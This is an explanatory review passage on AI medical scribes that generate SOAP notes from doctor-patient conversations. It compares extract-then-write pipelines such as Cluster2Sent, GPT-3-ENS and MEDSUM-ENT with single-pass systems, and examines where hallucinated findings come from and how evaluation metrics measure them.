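Some designers now divide the note instead of the conversation, so the model has the full transcript for each part it writes. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes a telehealth scribe that prompts GPT-4o with the transcript separately for each of three parts of the note, then runs a checking prompt on each. The scribe leaves the Objective section to the clinician. *JYVA at BeTraC* uses a similar division.

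When a text is too long for this, the merging stage can still use the source. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested legal and narrative texts, some longer than 100,000 tokens. They warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. Giving the merging model relevant passages from the original along with the partial summaries consistently produced better results than giving it the summaries alone. The second BART model in 2021 had no such passages, so it couldn't check a sentence about phlegm or a colonoscopy against the conversation and had only the sentence's plausibility to rely on.

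## Selecting and grouping utterances before writing (Cluster2Sent, 2021)

The chunk-and-rewrite pipelines turned every part of a visit into text and relied on a second model to drop what did not belong. A group at Carnegie Mellon University had already tried the opposite order, in which one model picks out the utterances worth recording and another writes only from those. Krishna, Khosla and colleagues posted their first results in May 2020 as *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations*. The revised version of August 2021, *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques*, names the best design Cluster2Sent and adds stronger writing models, a human evaluation and a test with simulated transcription errors.

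People had marked the correct output of the first stage by hand, so the team could use it as an oracle input and measure how much the extractor's mistakes worsened the summaries.

### Notes linked to their evidence

The data came from 6,862 real visits, more than half of them to cardiologists and most of the rest to family doctors. The average conversation lasted about nine and a half minutes and contained 1,500 words. Trained annotators, not the treating clinicians, wrote a SOAP note for each visit. A note has up to 15 subsections, such as Medications, Immunizations and Past Medical History, and averages 27 sentences.

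The annotators also marked the utterances that support each sentence of the note. Sentences have an average of 3.85 supporting utterances, though the most common number is one. A sentence with no evidence in the conversation would have stood out during this marking, so these notes probably contain less unsupported material than the ordinary clinical notes that other developers have trained on.

### Four ways to divide the work

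The team compared four designs, each of which moves more of the work from the writer to the extractor:

- **Conv2Note** is a single-stage system.
- **Ext2Note** first selects the noteworthy utterances, then writes the whole note from them.
- **Ext2Sec** decides which utterances belong to which subsection, then writes one subsection at a time. The writer receives the name of the subsection along with its utterances.
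- **Cluster2Sent** also groups each subsection's utterances into clusters and writes one sentence per cluster.

The best extractor uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each utterance into a list of numbers. It adds the speaker and the quarter of the visit the utterance comes from. A second network then processes the sequence in both directions, so the decision about each utterance also depends on the ones around it. It outputs 15 probabilities per utterance, one for each subsection, and an utterance can go to several subsections.

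In the 2020 version, the writer is a pointer-generator network, which produces text word by word. The probability of the next word w is

P(w) = p · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p) · P_copy(w)

where P_vocab is the probability of choosing w from the vocabulary learned in training, P_copy is the probability of copying it from the input, and p is a weight that the model recalculates at each word. Copying suits drug names and doses. But the vocabulary is always available too, so nothing in the design keeps an unmentioned drug out of the note.

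### The clustering rule

The clustering step uses no trained model. Within a subsection, it puts two selected utterances in the same cluster if the distance between them in the conversation is below a threshold. Suppose the extractor assigns utterances 12, 14 and 40 to Medications. With a threshold of 3, utterances 12 and 14 form one cluster and 40 another, so the note gets two sentences. With a threshold of 2, each utterance forms its own cluster, so the note gets three sentences.

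Krishna and colleagues tuned the threshold on 500 validation visits until the total number of clusters roughly matched the number in the human annotation. This keeps notes at about the right length on average but does not ensure the right number of sentences for any particular visit.

This simple rule works because doctors tend to deal with one subject at a time. In the annotated data, 38% of clusters contain a single utterance, and in 82% of the others the utterances are consecutive, so nearly nine in ten clusters are unbroken stretches of conversation. With correctly selected utterances, the rule gave a ROUGE-1 score of 66.1 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for the annotators' clusters. On a collection of business meetings, where people return to a subject after long gaps, the rule lowered the score by nearly seven points.

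The summarization model writes exactly one sentence for each cluster and cannot skip any. A wrongly selected utterance in the middle of a good cluster may do little damage, because the model can draw on the relevant utterances around it, but one far from any other selected utterance forms its own cluster and so gets a sentence in the note.

### What the extractor's errors cost

The best extractor reached a micro-F1 of 41.1, which combines precision and recall over all its decisions about which utterance belongs in which subsection. Its precision was 43.9%, so more than half of its selections were not marked in the annotation. Its recall was 38.6%, so it missed more than half of the marked utterances. The extractor is somewhat better than these figures suggest, because picking a neighboring utterance instead of the marked one counts as two errors even if both contain the same fact.

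The table shows ROUGE-1 for the 2020 versions of the four designs, with correct utterances (the oracle input) and with utterances from two extractors. The team tested the stronger of these extractors with all three designs that need one. It is slightly weaker than the best extractor, which is not shown.

| Design | Correct utterances | Stronger extractor | Weakest extractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
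| Conv2Note (no extractor) | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Ext2Note | 52.9 | 49.7 | 47.5 |
| Ext2Sec | 58.3 | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Cluster2Sent | 65.2 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Designs that depend more on extraction lose more when extraction goes wrong. With the stronger extractor, extraction errors lower the score by 3.2 points for Ext2Note, 7.1 for Ext2Sec and 9.6 for Cluster2Sent. Even with the weakest extractor, Cluster2Sent scores highest, while the other two designs fall below the single-stage system.

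The 2021 version replaced the pointer-generator with T5, a pretrained model. With T5-Small, Cluster2Sent scored 66.5 on correct input and 57.1 on predicted input, while the single-stage system scored 49.6. Extraction errors therefore removed more than half of the possible gain over the single-stage system. But that system still used a pointer-generator, so its lower score may be partly due to the older model.

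As in the chunking study, ROUGE is a poor direct measure of hallucination, since a note chosen at random from another patient scores 31.6. The oracle input removes errors, but it also gives the system the annotators' decisions about what deserved a sentence.

### Clean training input, noisy use

The team trained the writer only on utterances that annotators had marked, so every training cluster belonged to its subsection and supported a real sentence. The training data contained no examples of how to handle a cluster with nothing to report. In use, the writer received the extractor's selections, most of which did not match the annotation.

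Training on the extractor's own selections, an apparent remedy, is difficult because *Generating SOAP Notes* pairs each cluster with a sentence, and a wrongly selected cluster has no matching sentence. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), which describes a similar system for general text, gives this as the reason for keeping its writer fixed while the extractor is still learning. A developer could use an empty output as the target for such clusters, as Yim and colleagues did for missing parts of a note, but a cluster that is only partly wrong would still lack an obvious target.

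Noisy training can also teach a model to ignore its input. *GSum* (2020) tested a summariser that receives hints about a text's important content. The hints were either correct or produced by software.

| Hints in training | ROUGE-1 with software hints in use | ROUGE-1 with correct hints in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 43.8 | 55.2 |
| From software | 41.6 | 43.1 |

The model trained on correct hints did better even when it was given noisy hints. The model trained on noisy hints gained only 1.5 points when given perfect hints, so it had apparently learned to make little use of hints. Training on correct inputs was therefore not clearly a mistake for Cluster2Sent. But the *GSum* model can also use the source text when its hints are wrong, whereas the Cluster2Sent writer receives only the cluster.

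Su and colleagues did train their writer on predicted selections. Their task was easier because the extractor only sorted utterances into four classes and the writer produced one whole HPI, so every visit had a target. The extractor's F1 for HPI utterances was at least 0.74 with context. Yet a writer given the first 640 words of the visit matched or beat the systems that selected utterances on two of three ROUGE scores. The best selecting system had higher concept precision (0.660 against 0.625), but it had also trained on extra slices of long visits. Systems that only selected utterances and cut them off at the length limit reached 0.630 with one extractor and 0.645 with another. The researchers suspect that filtering leaves gaps that make the conversation harder to follow.

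### Where the false sentences come from

An extractor of this kind cannot invent a finding, because it passes on only what was said. A selection error becomes a false finding only when the writer turns it into a sentence. These sentences count as new false findings (g) in the formula for a two-stage system, even though the first stage's errors prompt them.

Clusters filed under the wrong subsection cause the most obvious hallucinations. In one published example, a patient remarks that the feeling after a broken leg never goes away completely. The team gave this exchange to the writing model under several subsection names. Under Medications, the model wrote "patient is on leg". Under Diagnostics and Appointments, it wrote that the patient was to have leg surgery, and under Immunizations, that the patient had had a flu shot. Summaries of other misfiled clusters described a patient as a non-smoker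 and mentioned the blood thinner Xarelto.

The flu shot is easy to explain because 20 of the 25 test notes with an Immunizations subsection mention one, and the 2020 writer included it almost every time. Doing so gave the subsection the highest ROUGE-1 of all 15, but it also produces a false vaccination whenever the extractor puts something else there. About 36% of the utterances that the extractor assigned to Immunizations did not belong. When the writer's input is only the leg remark and the word "Immunizations", nothing indicates that the exchange is in the wrong place, and the writer must still produce something.

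Pronouns cause a different kind of hallucination. When a doctor says "take it twice a day" and the drug's name falls outside the cluster, the summarization model inserts an arbitrary drug name. The published sample note may contain an example. The doctor proposes Lipitor and, four utterances later, says "we do it once a day with your other medications", but the note has "coumadin twice a day with other medications". Nobody in the printed conversation mentions Coumadin, a blood thinner. However, the team had changed drug names and doses to protect the patient's privacy, so the mismatch could have arisen during that editing.

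Even a cluster on the right subject can lead to an error in the note. One patient had been taking 500 mg of a drug and the doctor raised the dose to 1,000 mg, but the note recorded 500 mg as the prescription. Another note listed a planned operation under Past Surgical History. The summarization model also confused conditions with similar names, such as high and low blood pressure. All of these errors are distortions, and the first two are errors of timing.

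In one conversation, the doctor asks whether the patient is on digoxin, a heart drug, and the patient says yes. The writing model adds "history of heart disease", although nobody mentions the heart. Krishna and colleagues count this inference as correct, along with high cholesterol inferred from the drug pravastatin. They object to "check valves", which the model listed as a planned test after a doctor had explained that leaky heart valves were causing breathlessness. All three sentences probably come from the same learned associations. The model does not receive the rest of the visit, so it cannot check its inferences against it.

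In the last example, the conversation supports each sentence, but the note contradicts itself. A doctor asks about chest pain twice, once about the present and once about the moments before an earlier fall. The questions are far apart, so they form two clusters, and the note contains one sentence stating that the patient denies chest pain and another stating that the patient confirms it. The writer produces each sentence without access to the other, whereas a single-stage system at least has both questions in its input.

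The separation does make errors easier to trace. Each sentence comes from one known cluster, so software can show a clinician which words produced it. A clinician who saw the leg remark next to "flu shot" would spot that error immediately, but "take it twice a day" would be less helpful without the preceding turns. Abridge, which makes an AI scribe, now offers a similar function. According to its *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a user can highlight any text in a note to see the corresponding passage of the transcript and play the audio.

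### What human raters found

For the 2021 version, expert raters judged every sentence in the notes that three systems wrote for 45 conversations.

| | Conv2Note | Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | Cluster2Sent, T5-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usable sentences | 62.0% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| All sentences | 956 | 1,268 | 1,277 |
| True | 587 | 848 | 931 |
| False | 100 | 116 | 125 |
| Truth undecided | 11 | 19 | 16 |
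| Incoherent | 162 | 158 | 58 |
| Repetitive | 96 | 127 | 147 |

The first two systems use the same type of summarization model, so the rise from 62.0% to 69.0% comes from the change in design. A better model accounts for the further rise to 74.7%.

The published abstract claims that Cluster2Sent produces "significantly more factual and coherent sentences". Its notes do contain many more true sentences, but they also contain more false ones, about 2.8 per note with T5-Base against 2.2 for the single-stage system. The share of sentences that were false barely changed, from 10.5% to 9.8%. Most of the improvement with T5-Base came from a drop in incoherent sentences, from 17% to under 5%.

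Cluster2Sent does better when false sentences are counted as a share of those judged for truth. The last five rows add up to the total, so the raters evidently judged truth only for sentences that were coherent and not repetitive. Among those, the false share fell modestly, from 14.3% to 11.8% with the pointer-generator and 11.7% with T5-Base. But the notes were longer and contained slightly more false statements for the clinician to find. On the business meetings, the same share fell from 37% to 20% with T5-Base, but only to 36% with the pointer-generator. There, the better text generator seems to have mattered more than the extra stages.

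### Simulated transcription errors

All these tests used transcripts typed by people, whereas a product would normally use speech recognition. To simulate its errors, the team corrupted 10% or 30% of the words in the conversations. For each word picked at random, a spelling checker suggested alternatives, a phonetic algorithm kept those that sounded almost the same, and the software chose one at random. In an average visit, this changes about 150 or 450 words. If the errors are independent, a ten-word utterance has a 35% chance of remaining intact when 10% of words are corrupted and a 3% chance when 30% are.

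Systems trained on clean transcripts scored lower on the corrupted ones. Training on text with the same kind of errors recovered some of the loss. This training is possible because a garbled utterance, unlike a misfiled cluster, still has a correct target sentence.

Recovery in ROUGE does not guarantee fewer hallucinations, though. A model trained on garbled input and correct notes learns to guess what the speaker probably said and write words that are not in its input. This helps with common words, but the model may replace a garbled drug name with the most familiar drug. The simulation also only swaps words, whereas real speech recognition can drop or add them too.

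### Making the writer more faithful to its evidence

In *Generating more faithful and consistent SOAP notes using attribute-specific parameters*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Selvaraj (2023) tried to improve only the second stage. They used 146,920 pairs of human-marked evidence and note text from Abridge, reserving a tenth for testing.

Cluster2Sent specifies which subsection to write by including its name in the model's input. Ramprasad and colleagues built the differences between sections into the model itself. In BART, a component called cross-attention determines how much each input word counts towards the next output word. The researchers added a second cross-attention layer after the usual one, with separate versions for Subjective, Objective, and Assessment and Plan, and the section name determines which version is used. All sections share the usual layer, while the extra one can learn,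 for instance, that dosages matter more in a plan than in a list of symptoms.

Three measures compare the output with the human text. Concept F1 measures overlap in medical terms, and direction F1 measures overlap in labels such as "confirms" or "denies" and "start" or "stop". The third is the share of marked details, such as drug names and doses, that appear in the output.

| Writer | Concept F1 | Direction F1 | Details present |
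| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, section name in input | 61.7 | 24.9 | 66.9% |
| BART, section-specific layer | 62.8 | 28.1 | 72.4% |
| T5, section name in input (as in Cluster2Sent) | 59.0 | 18.6 | 64.9% |
| T5, section-specific layer | 59.0 | 22.3 | 65.8% |

The extra layer helped most with details and direction, and hardly changed the overlap in medical terms. The direction measure also counts a missing direction word as an error, so the low scores do not mean that most symptoms and drugs came out reversed. One medical expert compared 60 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote each, and found those from the modified BART more accurate and less often seriously wrong. In one example, ordinary BART treated the number 19 as a dose and added metformin, which the evidence did not mention.

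The paper also shows how scoring against reference notes can reward unsupported text. In an exchange used for the Past Medical History section, the doctor asks about the patient's breathing and the patient says it has been great. The human note says the patient had shortness of breath, and the modified BART wrote "Patient had breathing problem". The paper presents this as a successful inference. It may be, since doctors usually ask for a reason, but a reviewer who requires explicit support would count it as a hallucination. GPT-3.5, given two examples in the prompt, reported no relevant history of breathing problems, which the paper describes as a failure to infer.

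All of these results come from evidence that people selected. Ramprasad and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly predicted utterances could lead to inaccurate summaries, but say systems can predict evidence with "a high level of accuracy". That is true only in the technical sense of accuracy. The Cluster2Sent extractor scored almost 97%, but only about 3% of the possible assignments are correct, so an extractor that selected nothing would also have scored about 97%. A summary that is faithful to the wrong utterance does not help the patient. A layer that has learned what a section usually contains might even make the flu-shot problem worse, and only a test on predicted evidence could rule that out.

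### Selection and single-pass writing in 2026

Dividing a note by section has lasted better than dividing the conversation into clusters. The telehealth scribe in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* includes the full transcript in every section's prompt. This supplies the context whose absence caused the pronoun errors, and there are no clusters to misfile.

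The strongest recent results come from systems that don't select utterances before writing. *The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (Chun, Garcia Perera et al., 2026) reports on the BeTraC contest, whose entrants had to write SOAP notes directly from audio without passing any text between components. Every team wrote the note in a single pass. An LLM judge split each note into claims and checked them against the transcript.

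| System | Hallucinated claims, synthetic visits | Hallucinated claims, acted visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best system (TalTech, larger track) | 0.08% | 0.30% |
| Reference notes | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| Four untuned baseline models | 5.1% to 19.0% | 14.5% to 24.4% |

These figures cannot be compared with the 10% of false sentences in Cluster2Sent's notes, because the conversations, judges and unit of counting differ. Within the contest, the best of the trained systems hallucinated far less than the untuned models, without added stages. Training did not guarantee a low rate, since two fine-tuned systems in the smaller track had rates of about 19% on synthetic visits and 34% to 35% on acted ones. The winning team trained its model on synthetic visits and then rewarded it for including the same medical concepts as the reference notes. To limit unsupported content, the organisers' software had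 generated those reference notes from facts it first extracted from the transcript. The low rates fit the earlier evidence that cleaner training notes reduce hallucination, although the contest did not test this separately.

The new results also weaken the case for section-specific queries. The system in *JYVA at BeTraC* had the lowest hallucination rate in the smaller track on synthetic visits, at 0.22%. On acted visits its rate was 2.09%, while three small systems without such queries had rates between 0.73% and 1.25%.

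Because the contest banned intermediate text, it cannot show whether an equally well-trained pipeline would do better or worse. Chun and colleagues ran two pipelines that transcribed first, but they used untuned models and did not report the pipelines' hallucination rates. A low hallucination rate did not guarantee a complete note. In the larger track, only 0.42% of the runner-up's claims on acted visits were hallucinated, but the judge gave its notes 3.67 out of 5 for coverage, against 4.27 for the reference notes.

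## Listing the medical facts before writing the note (Curai Health, 2021 to 2023)

Cluster2Sent gave its summary-writing model raw utterances to interpret. Curai Health, which runs a text-based telehealth service, used lists of medical concepts instead. In 2021 its researchers used such a list to choose between finished summaries. By 2023 they were giving the list to the model that wrote the summary.

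### Choosing the summary that covers the most concepts

GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, wrote very different summaries depending on which worked examples its prompt contained. Chintagunta, Katariya and colleagues (2021), in *Medically Aware GPT-3 as a Data Generator for Medical Dialogue Summarization*, turned this instability to use. Their system, GPT-3-ENS, works on a short snippet of chat that runs from one doctor's question to the next:

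1. Software that recognises medical terms lists the concepts in the snippet, C*.
2. GPT-3 writes ten summaries, each time with a different set of 21 worked examples.
3. The same software lists the concepts in each summary, C_i.
4. The system keeps the summary with the highest value of |C_i ∩ C*| / |C*|.

The fraction is the share of the snippet's concepts that the summary mentions. C* is the same for all ten candidates, so the candidate that shares the most concepts with the snippet wins. The formula doesn't account for concepts that appear only in the summary, or for whether the patient reported or denied a symptom.

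If a patient writes, "I've had a cough and a fever since Monday, but no chest pain," C* contains cough, fever and chest pain. The last column shows precision, the share of the summary's concepts that appear in the snippet. GPT-3-ENS does not use precision.

| Candidate summary | Score | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cough and fever since Monday. | 2/3 | 2/2 |
| Cough and fever since Monday, no chest pain. | 3/3 | 3/3 |
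| Cough, fever and chest pain since Monday. Takes ibuprofen. | 3/3 | 3/4 |

The third candidate scores higher than the first and the same as the second, although it contains an invented drug and a reversed denial. Adding precision to the formula would penalise the invented ibuprofen but not the reversed denial of chest pain, because the patient did mention chest pain.

Choosing the candidate with the most coverage out of ten probably raises the number of false findings somewhat, because longer summaries tend to cover more and also have more room for mistakes. Chintagunta and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they list affirmations and relevance among the things a better selection rule should take into account.

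In one example, a doctor asks whether the patient has pain when noticing penile discharge, and the patient says no. The summary from a single GPT-3 run recorded that the patient denied both the discharge and the pain. The GPT-3-ENS summary correctly recorded that the patient denied only pain accompanying the discharge. Both summaries mention the same two concepts, so nothing obvious in the formula would favor the correct one.

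Curai used GPT-3-ENS to produce training data for its own smaller models. It did not intend the system to write notes for live visits, partly because that would have meant sending patients' conversations to an outside company. One of the smaller models, PEGASUS, scored 36.0 out of 100 for medical concepts after training on 6,400 summaries by doctors. It scored 40.0 after training on 6,400 summaries from GPT-3-ENS, which had needed only 210 examples written by doctors. Its score for negations rose from 21.1 to 28.9. Another model, DRSUM, did slightly worse on both measures with the GPT-3-ENS summaries than with the doctors' summaries. Both models did better when trained on a mix of the two kinds of summaries than on doctors' summaries alone. The discharge-summary experiment showed that models learn to imitate unsupported content in their training text, so any false finding that the selection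 rule missed could also have affected the models trained on GPT-3-ENS's summaries.

### Marking each fact as present, absent or unknown

The next system, MEDSUM-ENT, records the status that the 2021 formula left out. Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023), in *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, used a later version of GPT-3 for every stage:

1. **Extraction.** The model reads the patient's opening message and then each pair of doctor and patient turns separately. It lists the medical entities in each, such as symptoms and conditions, and marks them present, absent or unknown. The prompt reserves "unknown" for cases where the patient is unsure.
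2. **Resolution.** A separate prompt supplies the full dialogue and all three lists, and the model returns a cleaned list of unknowns.
3. **Writing.** The model receives the full dialogue and the lists, and writes a summary in six sections. These include Pertinent Positives, Pertinent Negatives, Pertinent Unknowns and Medical History.

The resolver exists because extraction from a single exchange cannot account for later answers. The worked example in its prompt starts with ten unknowns and keeps four. Cough and headache are removed because the patient has them, and fever because the patient does not have it. The resolver returns only the symptoms that are still unknown, so it cannot correct one that the extractor wrongly marked as present or absent.

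In one published conversation about a urinary tract infection, the patient answers "unknown" when asked about belly pain but later reports pain in the lower abdomen. The resolver was built for this kind of case. A summary from a single plain prompt lists abdominal pain as uncertain and also reports lower abdominal pain, while the pipeline's summary reports only the lower abdominal pain.

### Why the writer can correct the list, and why it may not

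The writer has access to the dialogue, so it can reject a false entity. It is prompted to leave out entities that are clinically inaccurate or irrelevant, and to add details from the conversation. Rejecting false entities should lower s, the chance that a false finding survives in the earlier formula for a two-stage system. The writer can also recover a true finding that the extractor missed. The formula has no term for this because it assumes that the second stage receives only the first stage's findings.

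But the prompt also instructs the model to use the extracted entities, and does not ask it to check each one's status. Copying an entry from a short, explicit list is easier than finding the line it came from in dialogues that average 46 turns. Both stages also use GPT-3, so it may misread the same line during extraction and again while writing the note.

The published summaries misstate some of the patients' answers, even though the writer had the dialogue in its input. The patient with the urinary infection says that the urine has no foul smell, but the pipeline and the plain prompt both describe the patient as unsure. In another conversation, a patient with asthma confirms a cough that brings up phlegm or mucus, but the pipeline's summary lists coughing up phlegm among the positives and mucus among the negatives. The paper does not include the entity lists for these visits, so either the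 extractor or the writer could have introduced the errors.

The plain prompt's summary contained a more serious error in the urinary case. It reported pain in the side below the ribs, which the patient had denied and which can mean an infection has reached the kidneys. The pipeline's summary didn't report this pain, but it also left out the patient's denial.

### What GPT-F1 measures

The team tested the system on 100 encounters from a telehealth platform. GPT-3 extracted the medical concepts from each section of the generated and reference summaries, then checked which concepts appeared in both, allowing for different wording.

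- **GPT-precision** is the share of concepts in the generated section that also appear in the reference section.
- **GPT-recall** is the share of concepts in the reference section that also appear in the generated section.
- **GPT-F1** is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

The metric compares each section separately, so a finding listed under the wrong status lowers the score. Suppose the reference lists fever, blood in the urine and foul smell as negatives, and vaginal discharge as the only unknown. If the generated summary moves foul smell to the unknowns, recall for the negatives falls to 2/3 and precision for the unknowns falls to 1/2. The F1 score is then 80 for the negatives but 67 for the unknowns, because a single mistake lowers the score more in a short section.

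Like concept precision in the 2021 chunking study, GPT-precision counts true findings as errors when the reference omits them, so it is not a measure of hallucination. Physicians produced the references by correcting drafts from an earlier GPT-3 model. If a physician overlooked a plausible false finding in a draft, the metric would count it as correct when a new summary repeated it. GPT-3 also did the scoring, so the summaries, the scores and the first drafts of the references all came from the same family of models.

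### Where the improvement came from

The table gives GPT-F1 for the plain prompt and three versions of the pipeline. The first two pipeline versions differ only in whether they use the resolver. Doctors rated the version in the last row.

| System | Positives | Negatives | Unknowns | History | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 72.9 | 71.7 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 58.5 |
| Pipeline without resolver | 72.1 | 69.4 | 46.4 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
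| Same pipeline with resolver (best) | 72.2 | 70.9 | 55.8 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| Pipeline that doctors rated | 71.8 | 70.2 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 58.7 |

Extracting the entities alone did not improve the average score. The resolver raised the score for unknowns from 46.4 to 55.8, but the scores for positives and negatives remained slightly below those from the plain prompt. Those two sections hold most of the symptoms a clinician would act on.

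Some of the gain may be chance. The resolver edits only the list of unknowns, yet the score for medical history also rose by 4.6 points when the team added the resolver. The resolver may have affected that score indirectly, but the team ran each version only once, with settings that allow the writer's wording to vary. The average of 62.3 is also the highest among the seven versions of the pipeline they tried. The lowest, 57.6, is below the plain prompt's average, although Nair and colleagues describe the pipeline's average as consistently higher.

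The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the plain prompt, which includes an instruction to "use the extracted entities" but doesn't provide any.

### What the doctors thought

Four doctors compared summaries of 50 randomly chosen encounters. They preferred the pipeline's summary in 66% of cases and the plain prompt's in 34%. They judged that the pipeline had captured all the relevant information in 40% of its summaries, most in 48% and some in 12%.

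GPT-F1 does little to explain the doctors' preference, because the version they rated scored almost the same as the plain prompt. They may have noticed improvements that the metric did not capture. Their instructions also included considering style and ease of reading, so the preference does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

Although the doctors preferred the pipeline, they judged that 28% of its summaries contained incorrect information that could harm the patient if another clinician acted on it. The causes included missed drug allergies and symptoms marked absent when the patient had them. Missed allergies are omissions, so 28% is not a hallucination rate. The doctors did not answer the same question about the plain prompt's summaries, so the figure does not show whether the pipeline made dangerous errors more or less common.

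### Extract-first writing with newer models

Later systems combine extraction, filtering and writing in different ways, and their results don't consistently favour the extra stages.

*ClinicSum* (Neupane, Tripathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that filters sentences instead of listing facts. The system splits the transcript into sentences and ranks them against one fixed request for subjective, objective, assessment and plan details. The ranking weights shared words and similar meaning separately. The note-writing step receives only the top-ranked sentences. Patients rarely use words such as "subjective" or "assessment", so matching on shared words probably contributes little.

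Four clinicians compared summaries of 20 consultations acted by theatre students. They preferred ClinicSum's summary 39 times and GPT-4o mini's 24 times, with 17 ties. Training could explain the whole difference, because the model that writes ClinicSum's summaries was trained on 1,473 summaries, while GPT-4o mini was only prompted. Neupane and colleagues state that the filter reduces hallucination, but they did not count hallucinations or test the model without the filter. They also treat GPT-4 Turbo's longer summaries as a likely sign of hallucination, although longer summaries may just contain more detail.

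The evaluation of SpecialtyScribe, DeepScribe's system for cancer clinics, does include a test without the earlier stages. An extractor lists the relevant information, and a checking stage compares each item with the transcript. It keeps items that appear there word for word or are close enough in meaning to a passage. The similarity threshold is low so that "hypertension" can match "high blood pressure". The checking stage then removes items that resemble the examples in the extractor's prompt more than they resemble the transcript. The writer receives the remaining items with their matching passages.

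This check is better suited to catching invented findings than distorted ones. "Denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain" share a subject, so a similarity score may accept either. The extractor also confused past, present and future for drugs and doctors' orders, a fault it apparently learned from the GPT-4 output used to train it. Goyal and colleagues added 3,000 to 4,000 training questions to correct this.

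Experts scored notes for 21 cancer visits on writing, accuracy, completeness and organisation, with a maximum total of 4.

| System | Expert score |
| --- | --- |
| Full SpecialtyScribe pipeline | 3.17 |
| Without the checking stage | 3.07 |
| Writer alone, given the whole transcript | 2.51 |
| GPT-4o, given the whole transcript | 3.28 |

Extraction seems to have mattered far more than checking. But the writing model had been trained on extracted items and short passages, so a full transcript was unfamiliar input. On ACI-Bench, the writing model alone had the same ROUGE-L score as the full pipeline, 0.24. GPT-4o got the highest expert score without any earlier stages. Extraction may still be worthwhile for a small model that is cheap to run.

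The most direct comparison of one-step and two-stage note writing comes from a National Taiwan University master's thesis, *Clinical Note Summarization from Outpatient Conversations Using Local LLMs* (Chen, 2025). Chen trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to fill in the fields of a note in one step. In the two-stage version, one model copied out the evidence for each field and another wrote the field from that evidence alone. The scores average three measures of similarity to the reference notes.

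| Test set | One stage | Best two-stage version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 real family medicine visits in Taiwan | 0.588 | 0.547 |
| 40 ACI-Bench visits | 0.622 | 0.518 |

Chen blames errors passed on from the evidence stage. The ACI-Bench results fit this explanation, since the evidence model was much less accurate there and the two-stage system fell further behind. On the Taiwanese visits, the two-stage system did better on the history of present illness, past medical history and family history, but much worse on current medications and the assessment.

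The assessment result may have a simpler cause. The one-stage model's ROUGE-1 score for that field is 0.5789, which is 11/19 to four decimal places. A system would get this score by matching the reference perfectly in 11 of the 19 visits and sharing no words with it in the other eight. Many fields in the reference notes contain only "na", so most of the trained model's score may come from leaving the field blank. The best two-stage version used a larger model that had not trained on these notes, and it may have left fewer fields blank. If so, its low score partly reflects filling in fields that should have been blank, which is relevant to hallucination but does not measure it.

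The thesis also tested summarising the conversation first. Even the "one-stage" result for the Taiwanese visits came from a model given a machine-written English summary of the Chinese conversation. The model scored 0.588 with summaries and 0.570 with full dialogues. The full dialogues had been machine-translated, which lost or added some utterances, so the test compared two kinds of preprocessing.

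The results for SpecialtyScribe, ClinicSum and the Taiwanese systems do not include hallucination rates. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared different versions, including one that lists individual facts before writing the note.

*Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Ahmed and Yousuf Sadeque, 2026) cites an entry in a 2023 note-writing contest whose notes got worse when its makers added tags for medical entities to the input.

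### What fact lists are used for in 2026

A single prompt can now include some of the restrictions that earlier designers built into separate stages. Faisal instructed models to use only what the dialogue states, not to add normal examination findings, and to write "No information provided" in an empty section. The instruction about examinations targets a known type of hallucination, though a model may still not follow it.

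Structured intermediate outputs can also make errors easier to trace. Hyperscribe, a scribe built into an electronic health record, turns a transcript into instructions, then parameters, and finally commands for the record. According to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), developers can use its logs to find which stage caused a failure. It detects instructions with one model call for a simple visit and divides the work by note section only for a complex one. Hyperscribe also uses information from the patient's chart, so a finding absent from the conversation may legitimately come from the chart.

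Fact lists can also help after the note is finished. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), a model lists the important facts in the dialogue and checks whether the note contains each one. This check measures coverage, as the GPT-3-ENS formula does. A separate prompt classifies claims in the note that may be inaccurate.

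## Errors inherited from interpreters and speech recognition

Most of the tests described so far gave the software an accurate transcript. In a clinic, a scribe starts from audio, and when the patient and clinician speak different languages, part of that audio is an interpreter's version of what they said. Mistakes by the interpreter or the speech-recognition software end up in the transcript, and a note-writing model that follows the transcript closely will repeat them.

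### Twenty deliberate interpreter errors

For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues wrote five clinical scenes containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors, modelled on those in earlier studies of medical interpreting. Ten errors changed what a patient or a child's caregiver said in Spanish, and ten changed what the clinician said in English. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out the scenes.

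In August 2025 the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. Vendor A explicitly supports Spanish, and vendor B used GPT-4o. Two investigators then checked which errors had carried over into the notes, and agreed on 39 of 40 decisions.

| Interpreter errors that reached the note | Vendor A | Vendor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All errors | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| In patient speech | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
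| In clinician speech | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

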